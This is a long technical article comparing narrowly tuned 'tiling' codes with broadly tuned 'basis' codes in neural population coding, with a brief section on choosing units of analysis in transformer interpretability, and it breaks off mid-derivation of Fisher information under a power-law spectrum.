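# Tuning curves versus basis codes in neural population coding and AI interpretability

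## Background: how a population of units represents a quantity

Population coding is the representation of a quantity by the joint activity of many units. The quantity might be the direction of a moving edge or an animal's position in a room, and the units might be neurons in a brain or artificial units in an AI model. Broadly, a population can do this in two ways. Many units can each respond to a narrow range of values and together cover the whole range, or units that each respond to a wide range of values can share a few underlying coordinates, much as any place on a map can be located by how far east and north it is. The difference matters to neuroscientists who want to know what a single cell contributes, and it now also matters to AI researchers, who must decide which parts of a model to examine when they explain how it works.

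Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and researchers usually measure a neuron's response by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second over a short window. The rate varies between presentations of the same stimulus, so experimenters average over repetitions. A tuning curve plots that average response against the value of a variable. The name comes from radio. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) likens a neuron that responds to one band of values to a receiver tuned to one station. Many tuning curves are bell-shaped, with a peak at the unit's preferred value, but a curve can also climb steadily or have several peaks. Only a flat curve carries no information about the variable. Artificial units output a number instead of spikes, and researchers can plot that number against a variable in the same way.

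### One direction, eight units or two

Suppose eight units represent a direction θ on a circle, with preferred directions spaced every 45° from 0° to 315°. Each unit's average response is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the angle between θ and the unit's preferred direction, and σ, which sets the width of the bell-shaped curve, is 25°. A unit's response is then 1 at its preferred direction, 0.20 at 45° away, and close to 0 at 90° or more. A single unit responds equally to directions the same distance on either side of its preferred direction, so the unit preferring 90° responds at 0.92 to both 80° and 100°. The response of the unit preferring 135° distinguishes the two, since it is 0.38 for 100° and 0.09 for 80°.

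Two units can replace the eight, one whose response equals cos θ and one whose response equals sin θ. The cosine unit is positive over half the circle, and an observer who knows only its value cannot tell θ from −θ. The two values together determine the direction exactly.

| Direction | Eight units, preferring 0°, 45°, 90°, 135°, 180°, 225°, 270°, 315° | Two units, cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|
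| 90° | 0, 0.20, 1, 0.20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 100° | 0, 0.09, 0.92, 0.38, 0.01, 0, 0, 0 | −0.17, 0.98 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 0, 0.20, 1, 0.20, 0, 0 | −1, 0 |

Firing rates cannot fall below zero, so a nervous system that uses coordinates with negative values has to represent those values some other way. The cricket uses pairs of neurons with opposite preferred directions. *Inference and Computation with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2003) describes four cricket neurons that respond to air currents like those a nearby predator stirs up. Their tuning curves are close to cosines cut off at zero, with peaks near 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, so one pair covers each axis.

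The eight units form a small tiling code, in which many narrowly tuned units, each preferring a different value, together cover a variable's range. The sine and cosine pair is the simplest case of a basis code, in which units respond broadly and each unit's response is a weighted sum of a few shared coordinates. The name "basis code" is not standard in either field. Pouget and colleagues draw nearly the same contrast using the terms "homogeneous" and "Cartesian".

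A basis code can have far more units than coordinates. For example, a hundred units could each have the response a cos θ + b sin θ, with a and b varying from unit to unit. Each response is a cosine whose height and peak depend on a and b, so the preferred directions could cover the whole circle, as they do in a tiling code. But two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, determine all hundred responses. An experimenter who knows only the preferred directions therefore cannot tell which code is present, and also needs the width and shape of the tuning curves.

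A readout is the computation that a later stage, or an experimenter, uses to extract a variable from the population. The most common model is the linear readout, a weighted sum of the units' responses. A unit that prefers 90° doesn't help distinguish 89° from 91°, because its average response to both is the same. Pouget and colleagues explain that the best weights follow the slope of the tuning curve, so the readout relies on units with preferences on either side of 90°.

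An experimenter's successful readout also does not show that the brain uses the same readout. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, point out that there is no prior reason to assume that the brain relies on the linear decoders that experimenters fit. Pohl, Meyniel and Ma (2026) accordingly treat it as a separate question whether a response is "functional", meaning that it makes information about a feature available to other cognitive processes.

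### Two meanings of "basis"

In linear algebra, a basis is a minimal set of vectors whose weighted sums produce every vector in a space. The term "basis code" follows this usage, with the shared coordinates as the basis and the units as sums of them. Much of neuroscience instead uses "basis function" to mean the tuned unit itself, and the sum is whatever a later stage computes from many such units.

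The standard example concerns the parietal cortex, a region that helps turn what an animal sees into movement. The position of an object relative to the head depends on where its image falls on the retina and where the eyes point. In *Spatial Representations in the Parietal Cortex May Use Basis Functions*, Pouget and Sejnowski modelled each parietal neuron as a bell-shaped function of retinal position multiplied by an S-shaped function of eye position. They simulated 121 such units and fitted different weighted sums of the same responses to produce one output unit tuned to position relative to the head and another tuned to position on the retina. Each had an average error below 5% of the maximum output.

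A "basis function representation" in Pouget and Sejnowski's sense is much closer to a tiling code than to a basis code, because they do not count linear functions as basis functions. They also considered a "vectorial" code for the parietal cortex, which is a basis code in the sense used here. Each unit in it has cosine tuning because it measures how far a position vector extends along the unit's preferred direction. This code predicts that a neuron's response should vary as a plane across the visual field, but the recorded visual responses were mostly bell-shaped. Responses to eye position fitted the prediction better, with about 80% of cells having a planar component.

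Pouget and colleagues had a computational reason for insisting on nonlinear units. Suppose a later stage must double an angle. With narrowly tuned units, the wiring is a lookup table that connects the 45° input to the 90° output, the 90° input to the 180° output, and so on. They show that with overlapping bell-shaped tuning curves, weighted sums of the tuned units' outputs can compute a wide range of functions. Sine and cosine units don't allow this, because any weighted sum of sin θ and cos θ is another cosine with one cycle per full circle, while cos 2θ equals 2cos²θ − 1, which requires squaring. The drawback of tiling is that, with several variables, a full set of tuned units in principle requires one unit for every combination of preferred values.

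Researchers also use "basis" in other senses. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe activity in the motor cortex as a potential "basis set" for commands to muscles, meaning a stock of shared patterns. AI researchers use "neuron basis" for the axes that a model's own neurons define. Such loose usage can cause confusion. Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code* that findings about neural codes often seem to contradict each other because researchers lack agreed definitions and because many coding properties depend on the choice of axes.

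### Activity space, dimension and mixing

Activity space has one axis for each unit, so the population's response at one moment is a point in it. As θ goes round the circle, the point travels along a closed curve. This curve is a circle in a plane for the cosine and sine units, and a loop that bends through eight-dimensional space for the eight tuned units. Such a curve, or the surface traced when two or more variables change, is a manifold.

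*The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reserves the word "manifold" for structure that recurs across sessions or animals, has a shape that linear projections miss, and has been shown to constrain what the population does. When a linear method has only found a flat set of axes that captures most of the activity, the paper calls the result a "subspace".

Jazayeri and Ostojic distinguish two kinds of dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a response on the manifold. It is one for any ring, because an angle is enough. Embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the manifold, which is two for a flat ring and larger for a warped one. Researchers commonly estimate embedding dimension from recordings by using principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which activity varies most,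 then counting how many are needed to account for some share of the variance, often 80%.

The two codes differ by that standard, although both have intrinsic dimension one. Two axes capture all the variance of the sine and cosine ring, but the best two capture only about 54% of the variance of the eight-unit ring, and it takes four to pass 80%. Narrower bell-shaped tuning curves would need even more axes, as Kriegeskorte and Wei show.

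Representational geometry is the set of distances and angles between population responses, regardless of what each unit encodes. In the two-unit basis code, responses to directions a quarter-turn apart are 1.41 apart in activity space, and responses to opposite directions are 2 apart, so the code preserves the layout of the circle. In the eight-unit tiling code, the distances are 1.44 and 1.47. Once two directions are far enough apart to excite different units, moving them further apart barely changes the distance between their responses.

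Tuning curves determine the geometry, but Kriegeskorte and Wei stress that different tuning curves can produce the same geometry, because rotating the whole set of responses changes every unit's tuning but preserves every distance. Individual axes matter more if the system has a privileged basis, a set of axes it treats differently from rotated versions of them. One reason to think neurons supply such axes is that firing rates cannot fall below zero, a limit that applies to each neuron separately.

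Most units outside the simplest experiments depend on more than one variable, which is called mixed selectivity. Let x be 1 when a stimulus moves right and 0 when it moves left, and let y be 1 when the animal must report the motion and 0 when it must ignore it. A unit with the response 2x + y has linear mixed selectivity, because its response is a sum of separate effects of x and y. A unit with the response xy has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because it fires only for rightward motion that the animal must report, and no such sum can reproduce that. Nonlinear mixed selectivity can be simple. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* includes the "grandmother" cell as an example, which responds to one combination of features and to nothing else.

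A mixed code can be low-dimensional or high-dimensional, so a researcher cannot infer the dimension of a population's code just from knowing that its single units are mixed. With any number of linear units like 2x + y, the four conditions lie in one plane, at the corners of a parallelogram. Adding the xy unit lifts one corner off the plane. A linear readout can then compute x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when exactly one of the two variables is 1. No weighted sum of linear units can separate the conditions that way. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a trade-off in which extra dimensions make it easier to extract many variables without interference, but arbitrary ones can harm generalisation to new situations. Bayones and colleagues report that neurons in association and premotor cortex have nonlinear mixed responses, but that their joint activity has low-dimensional structure.

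### From single neurons to populations

Neuroscientists have argued over the role of the individual neuron for more than a century. *Cellular computation and cognition* traces the dispute back to Camillo Golgi and the other "reticular" theorists, who favoured a network view of the cortex. The neuron doctrine prevailed, and came to hold that single neurons are both the structural and functional units of the nervous system. Electrodes that recorded one cell at a time suited this view. Investigators looked for each cell's receptive field, the feature of the world that activates it, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the cat's visual cortex whose firing depended on the position and orientation of an edge. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, this seemed to imply that any population must divide into classes of cells,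 each specialised for a different variable. Neurons in motor cortex fitted this scheme badly, because their activity correlated with both the path of a movement and muscle force, and the correlations changed over time.

The population view is also old. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that assemblies of connected cells were the basic unit, and in the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues combined the activity of many motor neurons into a "population vector" that pointed in the direction of a reach. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, define the population doctrine as the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. They consider the idea old, but the recordings from large numbers of neurons and the coherent set of concepts for analysing them new. They sympathise with the call to replace the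 single-neuron doctrine but do not think that a new level of analysis requires discarding others. Five years later, Bayones and colleagues take a similar position. They treat the single-neuron and population levels as complementary, and still count tuning functions among the most direct descriptions of the code in many sensory systems.

### The units of an AI model

Anyone who studies a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, faces the same choice. Its layers successively read from and add to a vector called the residual stream. Some are feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), and an MLP neuron is a hidden unit in one of these layers that outputs a single number. Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* presents one explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network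 stores more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild the model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own activation and direction.

Interpretability researchers also disagree about whether the neuron is the right unit of analysis, meaning the object that an explanation names, measures and intervenes on. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, warn that superposition can undermine explanations at the level of neurons, while Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. If a model represents a direction on a circle, the unit could be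 a neuron, a latent, or the whole ring, which is spread over many neurons or latents.

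## How the two codes are related mathematically

Tuning curves determine a population's representational geometry, but different tuning curves can produce the same geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei specify that tuning curves determine the geometry only when the noise (the variation in response from one presentation of a stimulus to the next) is known. If the noise is equally large in every direction, distances in activity space show how easily an observer can tell two stimulus values apart. If it is not, Kriegeskorte and Wei first rescale activity space to make the noise equal in every direction.

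### Rotating activity space

A short calculation shows why rotation leaves the geometry alone. Write f(θ) for the list of average responses to direction θ, and let Q be a rotation, which is a matrix with QᵀQ = I. If every response f(θ) becomes Qf(θ), the squared distance between the responses to two directions is

|Qf(θ₁) − Qf(θ₂)|² = (f(θ₁) − f(θ₂))ᵀQᵀQ(f(θ₁) − f(θ₂)) = |f(θ₁) − f(θ₂)|².

The tuning curves do change. Each new unit's curve is a weighted sum of the old curves, with weights given by the corresponding row of Q.

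Two of the eight tuned units from the background section prefer 90° and 135°. Rotating their response axes by 45° gives two new units, whose responses are the sum and difference of the old responses, each divided by √2. The old pair responds to 90° with (1, 0.20) and to 135° with (0.20, 1). The new pair responds with (0.85, 0.57) and (0.85, −0.57). In both pairs, the responses to the two directions are 1.13 apart. But the first new unit has a single broad hump centred on 112.5°, and the second is positive on one side of that direction and negative on the other. An experimenter who recorded only the new pair would describe the cells quite differently.

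The cosine and sine pair is unusual because rotating it shifts the curves' peaks without changing their shapes. Rotation by an angle α gives cos(θ − α) and sin(θ − α).

*Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (2022) applied a random rotation to recordings of about 20,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were viewing striped patterns at different angles. The rotated tuning curves looked nothing like the originals, but a linear readout trained on either version learned the same function and made the same errors. The algebra guarantees this result, so the recordings illustrate the argument rather than test it. They show how little an experimenter could learn about single cells from the performance of a linear readout.

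### A tiling code as a stack of Fourier pairs

Rotation can even turn bell-shaped tuning curves into sine waves. Suppose 36 units have preferred directions θᵢ every 10° around the circle and Gaussian tuning with a width σ of 20°. A unit's response depends only on θ − θᵢ and repeats every 360°, so a Fourier series can express it as a constant plus cosines of increasing frequency:

fᵢ(θ) = a₀ + a₁cos(θ − θᵢ) + a₂cos 2(θ − θᵢ) + a₃cos 3(θ − θᵢ) + …

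Each term separates into factors specific to the unit and factors that all the units share, because cos p(θ − θᵢ) = cos pθᵢ cos pθ + sin pθᵢ sin pθ. Every unit's response is therefore a weighted sum of the same coordinates, cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on, with different weights for each unit. So a tiling code also has shared coordinates, but more of them than a basis code has.

The width of the tuning curves determines how many frequencies carry substantial variance. For a Gaussian curve, the Fourier coefficient aₚ is proportional to exp(−p²σ²/2), with σ in radians, so the variance along each of the two axes at frequency p is proportional to exp(−p²σ²). In *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, De and Chaudhuri (2023) derive the same fall-off for large populations. Here σ is 0.349 radians and σ² is 0.1218.

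| Fourier pair | exp(−0.1218p²) | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ, sin θ | 0.885 | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| cos 2θ, sin 2θ | 0.614 | 30.1% | 73.5% |
| cos 3θ, sin 3θ | 0.334 | 16.4% | 89.9% |
| cos 4θ, sin 4θ | 0.142 | 7.0% | 96.9% |
| cos 5θ, sin 5θ | 0.048 | 2.3% | 99.2% |

Six linear dimensions capture 89.9% of the variance in a code for a single angle, so reaching 90% requires a seventh.

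The participation ratio avoids the somewhat arbitrary threshold used in counting axes. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal axes, the ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ². It equals n when n axes share the variance equally and is close to 1 when one axis has nearly all of it. In the example, each value in the table's second column occurs twice, once for the cosine and once for the sine. Including the small terms beyond the fifth pair, the variances sum to 4.078 and their squares to 2.590, so the ratio is 4.078²/2.590, or 6.4. De and Chaudhuri mostly leave the population's mean response in the calculation, which adds one more axis and would raise the ratio to 7.2.

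With cosine tuning, every coefficient after a₁ is zero, so two axes hold all the variance and the participation ratio is exactly 2, whether the population has 36 units or 36,000. Adding units of the same width to the tiling code also leaves its participation ratio at 6.4, but narrowing the curves raises it. At a width of 10° the ratio is 13.6, and it takes 13 axes to pass 90% of the variance. De and Chaudhuri prove that the number of axes needed for any fixed share of the variance grows as 1/σ. They connect this to the uncertainty principles of Fourier analysis, by which a function concentrated in a small region must have a spread-out spectrum. The pattern also appears in a trained recurrent network that nobody designed to have Gaussian tuning. *Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity* sorted that network's direction-tuned units by width into seven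 groups of 11. The groups with narrower tuning had higher-dimensional activity, and their responses traced longer paths as direction went round the circle.

One rotation of the 36 units aligns the axes with the Fourier pairs, so that one new unit gives a constant response and the others follow sine waves. The unit that follows cos 3θ has three equally preferred directions. None of the new units is narrowly tuned, but the population keeps the geometry of the tiling code. No rotation can turn the 36 tuned units into a code with two coordinates, because rotation preserves the variance along each principal axis. The contrast between tiling and basis codes therefore combines two separate properties. The first is the number of coordinates with appreciable variance, which belongs to the geometry and which a researcher can measure without knowing what any single unit does. The second is whether individual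 units are narrowly tuned, which depends on how the units' axes are oriented relative to that geometry.

### Fisher information

Fisher information is a common measure of how precisely a population represents a variable. Let p(r|θ) be the probability of the response r when the direction is θ. The Fisher information J(θ) is the average, over responses, of the squared derivative of log p(r|θ) with respect to θ. It is large when a small change in direction makes the observed response much more or less probable. No unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below 1/J(θ).

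Suppose each unit's response is fᵢ(θ) plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Then, apart from a constant,

log p(r|θ) = −Σ(rᵢ − fᵢ(θ))²/2s²,

and its derivative is Σ(rᵢ − fᵢ(θ))fᵢ′(θ)/s², where fᵢ′ is the slope of the tuning curve. The term rᵢ − fᵢ(θ) is just the noise in unit i. Squaring the sum and averaging removes every product of two different units' noise, since those are independent, and leaves s² for each unit's own. The result is

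J(θ) = Σfᵢ′(θ)²/s² = |f′(θ)|²/s².

Fisher information is thus the squared speed at which the response moves through activity space as θ changes, relative to the noise. A rotation Q doesn't change it, because |Qf′|² = f′ᵀQᵀQf′ = |f′|², and noise of equal size in every direction has the same distribution after a rotation. Kriegeskorte and Wei prove the stronger result that for every response of the original code, the rotated code has an equally probable response that supports the same conclusions about θ. An ideal observer who knows the rotation therefore makes the same errors with either code.

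The 36 tuned units and the 36 Fourier units both have J = 14.5/s² at every direction. By comparison, 36 cosine-tuned units with responses fᵢ(θ) = (1 + cos(θ − θᵢ))/2, which are scaled between 0 and 1 like those of the tuned units, have J = 4.5/s². If s is 0.1, the smallest standard deviation an unbiased estimate can have is 1.5° for the tuned units and 2.7° for the cosine units. These limits differ because the tuned and cosine codes have different geometries.

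Fisher information concerns only small changes in the variable. Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate this limitation by bending a curve of fixed length until it folds back alongside itself. The Fisher information stays the same at every point, but values on opposite sides of the fold now have similar responses, and with enough noise an observer will confuse them. Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues (2022), in *Random Compressed Coding with Neurons*, study a code in which such confusions matter a great deal. A large layer of units with bell-shaped tuning feeds a much smaller layer through random weights, so each unit in the second layer has an irregular tuning curve with many peaks. When the first layer's tuning is narrow, the second layer's response follows a long, tangled path, which gives fine local resolution but also occasional "catastrophic" errors, in which the estimate lands far from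 the true value. The first layer's tuning has to be wide enough to keep those errors rare. At the best width, the error falls exponentially with the number of units in the second layer. In standard populations with bell-shaped tuning, it falls only as 1/√N, or as 1/N if the width is also optimised.

### What breaks the equivalence

Rotated codes are seldom interchangeable in a real system. One reason is that the noise may not rotate with the tuning curves, as it does in the proof. Noise that is correlated between units is larger in some directions of activity space than in others, so rotating the tuning curves without rotating the noise changes the information. A code carries more information when its response changes along directions with little noise.

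Another reason is that the size of a neuron's noise usually depends on its firing rate. Noise is often approximated as Poisson, which means the variance of the spike count equals its mean. The Fisher information of independent Poisson units is Σfᵢ′(θ)²/fᵢ(θ), where fᵢ is now the expected spike count. Each term is divided by that unit's own expected count, so the information depends on the individual units. If a unit's expected count is 10 spikes and changes by 2 spikes per degree, it contributes 4/10 = 0.4. If a constant background adds 10 spikes to the count, the slope stays the same but the contribution falls to 4/20 = 0.2. With Gaussian noise of fixed size, the background would not change the contribution.

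Rotation produces negative responses, but firing rates cannot be negative. Each sine-wave unit in the rotated code therefore needs a background, a constant added to its response to raise the lowest point to zero. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the possible firing rates as a box, with each side running from zero to one neuron's maximum rate, and note that a given curve may fit inside the box in some orientations but not in others. The same constraint helps explain why localised tuning emerges in many models of the brain.

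Backgrounds also add spikes, which use energy. If each of the 36 tuned units has a peak response of one spike, the population fires about 5.0 spikes for any direction. The Fourier units, with the smallest backgrounds that keep them non-negative, fire about 7.3 on average, or 46% more. With Poisson noise, the tuned units have a Fisher information of 41 at every direction. The Fourier units have only 35 at 0°, but they average 70 around the circle because the high-frequency units need little background and so have little noise. The two codes therefore no longer perform equally under Poisson noise, and which is better depends on the direction and on whether the average or the worst case matters more.

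Bordelon and colleagues tested the energy argument on their mouse recordings. They rotated the responses at random around the neurons' spontaneous activity, added the smallest backgrounds that made every response non-negative, and compared the total activity with that of the real code. The real code used much less activity, both for striped patterns and for natural images. Random rotations are a weak comparison, since mixing selective neurons at random nearly always produces less selective ones, and a computer search found rotations that used even less activity than the real code. The measurements were also of calcium signals, which track spikes indirectly, although electrical recordings gave the same result. The finding at least shows that the neurons' actual axes are not an arbitrary choice among equivalent ones.

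A nonlinear readout can also depend on the axes if it applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. A readout that applies the function to a weighted sum of all the units can compensate for any rotation by changing its weights. Suppose a readout squares the responses of the cosine and sine units and then takes a weighted sum. It can compute cos 2θ, since cos²θ − sin²θ = cos 2θ. A 45° rotation preserves the geometry but changes the squares to (1 + sin 2θ)/2 and (1 − sin 2θ)/2, so the readout can now compute sin 2θ but not cos 2θ. A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately thus gives a system a privileged basis. The axes also matter when a readout has access to only some of the units. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that such a readout benefits when the information it needs is concentrated in the units it can reach.

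### What a linear readout can extract

A linear readout can only produce weighted sums of a code's shared coordinates, which is why it could not double an angle using the sine and cosine units in the background section. However many cosine-tuned units it reads, it can compute only a cos θ + b sin θ, plus a constant if the units have baseline activity. It can therefore compute how far a direction points east or north, but it cannot respond only to directions near 90°.

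The tiling code provides many more frequencies, and sums of enough frequencies can approximate almost any function of θ that is smooth compared with the width of the tuning curves. Noise limits this in practice. The high-frequency axes have little variance, so a readout needs large weights to recover them, and large weights amplify the noise. With s = 0.1, the noise in the best linear readout from the 36 tuned units has a standard deviation of 0.09 for cos θ, 0.11 for cos 2θ, 0.22 for cos 4θ, and 4.2 for cos 8θ, which is several times the size of the signal.

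The basis code is better for reading out its own coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. Its 36 cosine units give a readout of cos θ with noise of only 0.05, about half that of the tiling code, because all their variance lies on two axes. A system that only needs these two coordinates would gain nothing from the tiling code's additional axes, but one that must compute functions nobody can specify in advance has good reason to accept the extra noise that comes with them.

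The same trade-off affects how quickly a readout learns. Bordelon and colleagues analyse a readout that adjusts its weights to fit examples, and show that it needs fewer examples to learn the components of a function that lie along high-variance axes. In one simulation, they compare a code with smooth tuning curves to one with rapidly varying tuning curves. With 12 examples, the smooth code supports an accurate readout of a slowly varying function but not of a rapidly varying one, and the reverse holds for the other code. With 120 examples, both codes support accurate readouts of both functions. In another simulation, the readout learns a function that is a single bump on the circle. With about 10 examples, tuning of intermediate width gives the lowest error. With many examples, the narrowest tuning does best, although it did worst at the start.

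Kriegeskorte and Wei call a narrowly tuned code a "splitter" and a broadly tuned one a "lumper". The terms fit these results because when two directions excite separate groups of units, a training example at one has almost no effect on a readout's answer at the other. This helps if the right answers for the two directions are unrelated, but if they are similar, the readout needs more examples than necessary.

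### Tuning width and the number of variables

For a single angle, narrower tuning gives more Fisher information. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, showed that the effect of tuning width depends on how many variables the population encodes. If each unit has a bell-shaped response to D variables, with the same width σ for each variable, the Fisher information about any one of them is proportional to σ^(D − 2). The rule doesn't depend on the exact shape of the tuning curves or the distribution of the spikes, and it allows for some correlation in the noise.

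A stimulus excites the units whose preferred values lie within about one tuning width, σ, of it in every variable. With a fixed density of units, the number of active units grows as σᴰ, where D is the number of variables. Broader tuning curves are also shallower, with slopes proportional to 1/σ, so each active unit contributes information proportional to 1/σ². The total information is therefore proportional to σᴰ⁻². Doubling the width halves the information when there is one variable and leaves it unchanged when there are two. With three variables, it doubles the information because the gain in active units outweighs the loss of slope.

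The rule assumes a fixed density of units and no constraint on activity. If spikes are limited, narrow tuning is better for any number of variables, because the total number of spikes also grows as σᴰ, so the information per spike is proportional to 1/σ². Width still has a lower limit, since tuning curves too narrow to overlap leave gaps in the values they cover. *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons* makes this point and also considers units with a different width for each variable. One variable is represented most accurately when units are tuned narrowly to it, which gives steep slopes, and broadly to all the others, which keeps many units active.

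The larger problem for tiling is the number of units, since covering every combination of D variables with 36 preferred values each takes 36ᴰ units. The number of axes also grows exponentially with D. Gaussian tuning to several variables is a product of Gaussian curves, one for each variable, and De and Chaudhuri note that the participation ratio of such a product is the product of the separate ratios. The table follows their convention of not subtracting the mean response. Its last column is for a basis code that gives each angle its own cosine and sine.

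| Angles encoded (D) | Information when the width doubles | Units in the tiling code | Participation ratio of the tiling code | Coordinates in the basis code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.5 | 36 | 7.2 | 2 |
| 2 | × 1 | 1,296 | 52 | 4 |
| 3 | × 2 | 46,656 | 370 | 6 |
| 4 | × 4 | 1,679,616 | 2,660 | 8 |

Broader tuning reduces the number of units needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If preferred values can be spaced one width apart, three angles require 5,832 units at a width of 20° and 729 at 40°. In De and Chaudhuri's calculations, even broad Gaussian tuning to eight variables requires more than 600,000 axes to capture 95% of the variance. They find that the exponential growth stops only when the curves are so wide that each unit responds appreciably to every possible value. An experimenter who counts straight axes can therefore greatly overestimate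 the number of variables a population encodes.

The basis code in the last column is much smaller, but it supports fewer linear readouts. A linear readout can compute sums of functions of each angle, but not cos(θ₁ − θ₂), which measures how closely the two directions agree, because that requires products such as cos θ₁ cos θ₂. A tiling of both angles allows this readout, as does any other code whose units combine the angles in a suitable nonlinear way.

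A population can also tile one variable with tuning curves and encode another in the overall size of its response. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulate units tuned to the orientation of a pattern, with the pattern's contrast multiplying every response by the same factor. At each contrast, the population's responses to all orientations form a ring. Higher contrast enlarges the ring without changing the units' preferred orientations, so the rings for all contrasts together form a cone. Encoding contrast therefore requires no extra units and no axes beyond those that already contain the ring and its mean. Contrast does affect the encoding of orientation, since the Fisher information about orientation rises with contrast.

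## Where brains cover a variable with narrowly tuned units

Tiling needs the fewest units when a population encodes only one or two variables, and the clearest examples in the brain are populations that do this. Hubel and Wiesel found orientation-tuned neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Different neurons prefer different orientations. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* notes that researchers have found such neurons in every mammal examined, including carnivores, primates, rodents and marsupials.

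### Orientation

Ringach, Shapley and Hawken (2002), in *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1*, measured the tuning of 308 V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques. They recorded each neuron's response to drifting stripes, which they rotated in steps of 15° or 20°, and averaged the firing rate over four seconds at each step. In a typical neuron, the response fell to 71% of its peak when the stripes were 23.5° from the preferred orientation. They also measured circular variance, which takes in the whole tuning curve and is 0 for a neuron that responds to a single orientation and 1 for a neuron that responds equally to all of them. The median was 0.61, which is not very selective. Many neurons with a sharp peak also fired at a lower rate for every other orientation, and weakly tuned neurons were common in all layers of the cortex.

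*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound* expresses tuning width as a standard deviation, like σ in the earlier examples, and reports medians of 23.0° for 408 macaque V1 neurons and 18.7° for another 387. In mice, *An Unexpected Dependence of Cortical Depth in Shaping Neural Responsiveness and Selectivity* classified 3,833 of 5,020 responsive neurons as orientation selective. Their bandwidth was 32.4° near the surface and 42.6° in layer 4, and even the least effective orientation evoked about a fifth of the peak response.

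These curves are wide for a variable that repeats every 180°, since a width of 23° covers the same share of that range as 46° does of a full circle. By the Fourier calculation in the previous section, a population in which every neuron had this width would have 87% of its variance on two axes and 99.5% on four. By variance alone, such a population is closer to a basis code than to the 36-unit tiling code, although its preferred orientations cover the whole range. Real populations also contain narrower curves, which spread the variance over more axes.

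Tuning width is also a poor guide to how well a group of neurons distinguishes orientations. In *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024) recorded from many macaque neurons at once and trained classifiers to tell apart 153 pairs of orientations from the responses of ten neighbouring neurons. The classifiers did best with neurons in layer 4C, which receives much of the input from the eyes. These neurons were about as selective for orientation as those in other layers, but they responded more consistently from trial to trial. Large populations can also resolve differences much smaller than a tuning width. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* analysed the responses of up to 21,469 mouse V1 neurons to orientations between 43° and 47°, and reports that information about this small difference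 kept growing as more neurons were included.

### How many dimensions visual cortex uses

The responses of V1 neurons depend on much more than orientation, including the position and width of stripes, so natural images should drive them along many more axes. To measure how many, Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 V1 neurons while mice viewed large sets of images, including 2,800 photographs, according to *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020). They ranked the principal axes of the responses by variance and found that the variance on the nth axis was roughly proportional to 1/n. This is a power law, n^(−α), with α of about 1, and it has no natural cut-off. If 2,800 axes followed it exactly, the first ten would hold 34% of the variance and the first hundred 61%.

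Stringer and colleagues also proved that the variances of a smooth code must fall faster than a certain rate. A code is smooth, in this sense, if a tiny change in the stimulus produces only a tiny change in the response. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, use a single angle θ to explain the limit. Suppose the population's coordinates are n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which makes the variance at frequency n proportional to n^(−α). Differentiating with respect to θ multiplies each coordinate's size by n. The squared speed at which the response moves through activity space is therefore

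Σn² · n^(−α) = Σn^(2−α).

With α = 4, this sum never exceeds 1.65, however many frequencies the code includes, but with α = 2, every frequency adds 1, so the sum grows without limit. The sum stays finite only when α is greater than 3. At 3 or below, the curve becomes a fractal as the number of neurons approaches infinity, and nearly identical stimuli can evoke very different responses.

With d variables, the number of frequency combinations up to frequency k grows as kᵈ, so the nth axis has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The sum becomes Σn^(2/d − α), which is finite only if α exceeds 1 + 2/d. This limit is 3 for one variable, 2 for two, and close to 1 for natural images, which vary in very many ways. Tatsukawa and Teramae write that the measured exponents agree well with 1 + 2/d. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that the cortex uses as many dimensions as it can while keeping its responses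 smooth, which would balance expressiveness against robustness.

Tatsukawa and Teramae's own calculation challenges part of this explanation. They add noise of standard deviation σ₁ to the stimulus and σ₀ to each neuron, and find a Fisher information of

J = H/(σ₀² + σ₁²H), where H = Σn^(2−α).

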